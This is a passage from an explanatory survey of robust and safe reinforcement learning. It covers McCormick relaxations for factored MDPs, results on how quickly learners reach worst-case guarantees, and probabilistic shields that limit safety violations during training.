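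Multiplying the intervals makes the planner too pessimistic. Suppose a large delivery earns 2, a small one earns 1 and a breakdown earns nothing. The expected reward is $(1-q)(1+p)$, which is at least $0.7\times1.2=0.84$. The impossible distribution gives $2\times0.14+0.44=0.72$, which understates the guarantee by 14%.

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case can be found by checking corners only. If each variable's uncertainty set has flat sides, as sets made from intervals do, there is always a worst case in which every variable's distribution is at a corner of its own set. In the example, there are four combinations of corners:

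| $p$ | $q$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.12 |

This is because every permitted product is a weighted average of the corner products, and the expected reward of an average can't be lower than the lowest of the rewards being averaged. For the same reason, letting the adversary use averages that aren't products, such as the one above, wouldn't lower the worst-case expected reward.

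Checking corners is exact but can be slow. An uncertainty set for a variable with ten possible values can have 252 corners, and two such variables then have 63,504 combinations. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore also use the McCormick inequalities, which date from 1976. They replace the product $pq$ with a new variable $h$ and require

$$\begin{aligned}
h&\ge \underline q\,p+\underline p\,q-\underline p\,\underline q, & h&\ge \overline q\,p+\overline p\,q-\overline p\,\overline q,\\
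h&\le \underline q\,p+\overline p\,q-\overline p\,\underline q, & h&\le \overline q\,p+\underline p\,q-\underline p\,\overline q,
\end{aligned}$$

where lines below and above a letter mark the ends of its interval. Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. For example, $p-\underline p$ and $q-\underline q$ are both at least zero, so their product is too, and multiplying it out gives the inequality at the top left.

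With the example's numbers, the inequality at the bottom right is $h\le0.3p+0.2q-0.06$, so $h$ can be 0.18 only if $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$. The corresponding inequalities for "large, no breakdown" then require its probability to be at least 0.42. This rules out the impossible distribution, which gives it a probability of 0.14. The lowest expected reward the inequalities permit is 0.84, which is the exact answer.

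All these constraints are linear, so a standard linear program can find the worst case. For more than two variables, the method multiplies in one variable at a time. The constraints may still allow some impossible distributions, but these can only make the guarantee lower than necessary. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that earlier planners for robust factored MDPs approximated the value function in ways that gave no such guarantee.

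Planning still takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Two variables with ten values each need 441 constraints, and eight yes-or-no variables need 7,201. With 20 machines, a single state and action would need about 80 million.

### Results with known uncertainty and with learning

Schnitzer and colleagues first tested the planners without learning, letting each component probability vary by up to 0.025 from its true value. They computed the exact figures by checking every corner of the uncertainty set.

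| Problem | Exact guarantee | Multiplying intervals | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (chance of success) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drones (chance of success) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Stock trading (reward) | 25.43 | 17.60 | 25.43 |
| SysAdmin (reward) | 50.70 | 46.66 | 50.70 |
| Chain (steps, fewer is better) | 331.34 | 451.28 | 331.34 |
| Frozen Lake (steps) | 216.01 | 242.05 | 216.01 |
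| Herman's protocol (steps) | 20.64 | 23.82 | 20.64 |

The McCormick method matched the exact value in all seven problems, while multiplying intervals gave values that were 8% to 36% off. On the aircraft problem, checking every corner took 2,536 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the McCormick method and 6 seconds for multiplying intervals. The McCormick method was hardly faster than checking every corner on SysAdmin, where each machine's uncertainty set has only two corners.

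McCormick also matched the exact value at the five other levels of uncertainty tested, though the paper does not prove that it always will. Worst-case guarantees weakened quickly as uncertainty grew. When the aircraft probabilities could vary by 0.1 instead of 0.025, the exact guarantee fell from 0.73 to 0.04.

In the learning experiments, four learners each processed a million trajectories, with 99.99% confidence in the guarantee. One was flat, and the other three were given the structure but combined the components differently. The L1 variant puts a single margin of error around each component's estimated distribution and adds the margins using the error-addition lemma. The other two use separate intervals, which one combines by multiplication and the other with McCormick. The table shows how many trajectories each learner needed to match the flat learner's final guarantee.

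| Problem | Guarantee | Flat | L1 | Multiplying intervals | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen Lake | 72.84 steps | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Stock trading | 3.90 | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| SysAdmin | 35.34 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Drones | 0.07 | 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

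Structure helped in every case, but how much it helped depended heavily on how the learner used it. On SysAdmin, the L1 variant cut the number of trajectories needed by only a quarter, while McCormick cut it by almost 99%. Multiplying intervals beat the L1 variant on every problem except drones.

Some of these guarantees are too weak to be much use. In the aircraft problem, 0.50 means the agent's plane will reach the other side without a collision at least half the time. The guarantee for the drones is a 7% chance of a safe delivery. The table therefore compares how quickly the learners reach a modest guarantee but does not show how much data an operator would need before deploying the policy.

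### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to the learner's final policy. The learner collected its data with optimistic policies, which it recomputed whenever a component's count had doubled. It therefore explored much as factored Rmax does, and nothing prevented collisions while it did so.

Schnitzer and colleagues do not report the number of collisions. If, say, one trajectory in ten ended in a collision, the McCormick learner would have had 6,000 collisions before reaching its guarantee of 0.50, and the flat learner 100,000. That would be a large reduction, but it holds only if both learners collided equally often.

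Schnitzer and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any way of collecting the data, so the learner could use a careful baseline's logs instead of this kind of exploration. In the ten-variable example, suppose the logs never show action $a$ in the harmful setting, $X_1=X_2=1$. The adversary can then make harm certain there, and if the reward function includes a large enough penalty for harm, the robust policy avoids $a$ in those states. However, the policy also avoids any harmless action with too little data.

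If the assumed structure is wrong, the real environment may lie outside the uncertainty set. In the earlier example, a power cut makes two machines fail together with probability 0.05. Suppose the learner correctly estimates that each machine's failure rate is between 0.04 and 0.06. The factored model then allows a double-failure probability of at most $0.06\times0.06=0.0036$, about one fourteenth of the true figure. More data would narrow the intervals and make the false guarantee look more precise.

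Schnitzer, Abate and Parker later found a partial check on the assumed structure in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026). The paper covers problems in which many transition probabilities depend on a few unknown quantities, whether or not the state consists of variables. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through at a given position is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the designer knows the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ for each position but not the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

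Each confidence interval for a transition limits the possible reliabilities, and the learner keeps only the values that satisfy every limit. Observations at one position can therefore narrow the range at another. The labels of Engelen and colleagues can pool data only between transitions with exactly equal probabilities.

On the smallest of three rover problems, a learner that only pooled equal probabilities used 100,000 trajectories to bound the optimal policy's chance of success between 0 and 0.797. Also combining the limits narrowed that range to between 0.488 and 0.515 with the same data. The improvement was small on some other problems.

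Sometimes no values satisfy all the limits. Suppose the data put $\theta_1$ between 0.8 and 0.9 and $\theta_2$ between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position where both channels have a weight of one half, the chance of success must then be between 0.7 and 0.8. If the interval measured there is 0.4 to 0.5, the limits contradict each other. With the right structure, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so it is evidence against the designer's formula. The learner can then fall back on the separate intervals. The check can't detect a mistake that affects only situations missing from the data.

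### Shields that apply during training

Other work uses shields, like the one Galesloot and colleagues added to SPIBB, to limit harm during the trials themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues calculated the risk of each action from a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment. Their shields also greatly reduced the number of episodes needed for learning in a Pac-Man game and a service-robot case. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout learning, but also assumes that the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics.

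Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the known model with a robust MDP learned from samples. Their shield gives the agent a budget for the probability of a safety violation. The worst-case expected budget after each action must not exceed the current budget. This prevents the agent from taking one permitted risk after another, as it can under the shield of Galesloot and colleagues. For example, an agent that starts with a budget of 0.2, takes a 19% risk and survives has $(0.2-0.19)/0.81$, or about 1.2%, left for the rest of the run.

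With high confidence, the chance of a violation stays within the budget for every policy the agent runs in training, not just the last one. But the method first needs simulator samples of every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones, so it moves the unsafe trials into simulation. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each pair. With too few, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. A shield based on simple estimates, without intervals, often violated the requirement when samples were few. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on only 15 episodes per policy, with three random seeds, so the evidence for the guarantee is mainly their proof.

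### Adaptive probabilistic shielding

A robot may have no simulator that can start in any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this case. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and always starts from the same state. It learns the probabilities, the shield and the policy together:

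1. Every 1,000 episodes, estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far, usually as intervals, and compute a new shield.
2. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent could still avoid unsafe states for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95.
3. If no action meets this standard, the shield permits the safest one and any others within 0.01 of it.
4. At each step, take the best permitted action with probability 0.95. Otherwise pick an action at random, *ignoring the shield*.

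The agent takes random actions because a cautious shield can stop it from learning. The shield blocks actions that are known to be dangerous and actions about which it has too little data, and the agent can't find out that the latter are safe without trying them. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five environments. But the shield cannot guarantee safety during training, because the agent takes about five random actions in an episode of 100 steps.

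The default method for calculating intervals also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues tested intervals with one, but these sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action that met its standard.

They ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the agent had about as many safety violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities, and an agent with no shield generally had more. They graph these training results and give exact figures only for the final policies. The table shows the chance that a final policy produces an unsafe episode, depending on how many steps ahead the shield looks.

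| Environment | 6 steps | 100 steps (default) | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Antlion (passing a predator) | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Sinkholes | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity (flying near a gravity well) | 47.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the figures were 40.1% for crossroads and 99.2% for gravity, so the default shield made a large difference in both. The crossroads environment has a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead still let the agent take the dangerous road. But looking further ahead reduced the average reward in the gravity environment, from 24.61 with 6 steps to 8.27 with 100 and 1.24 with 200.

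On the aircraft problem, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's standard of 5%. Often no action met that standard, so the shield permitted the least bad one. The shield also favoured familiar routes. An imperfect route with a lot of data had narrow intervals and so looked safer than a better route with little data, and the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route. An optimistic shield, which judged actions by the most favourable probabilities, produced a safer final policy here.

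The effect of updating the shield more often also varied by environment. In the gravity environment, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the unsafe share from 8.2% to 0.0%, but the average reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. On the aircraft problem, the same change raised the unsafe share from 7.0% to 12.9%.

Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities separately for every state and action, without using variable structure. Their estimates improved most slowly on the aircraft problem, where another plane changes altitude at random. A learner that ignores this structure has to relearn the other plane's behaviour for every position of its own. Schnitzer and colleagues use a version of the problem in which the two planes are separate variables that move independently until they collide, so what the learner observes about the other plane applies wherever its own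 plane is.
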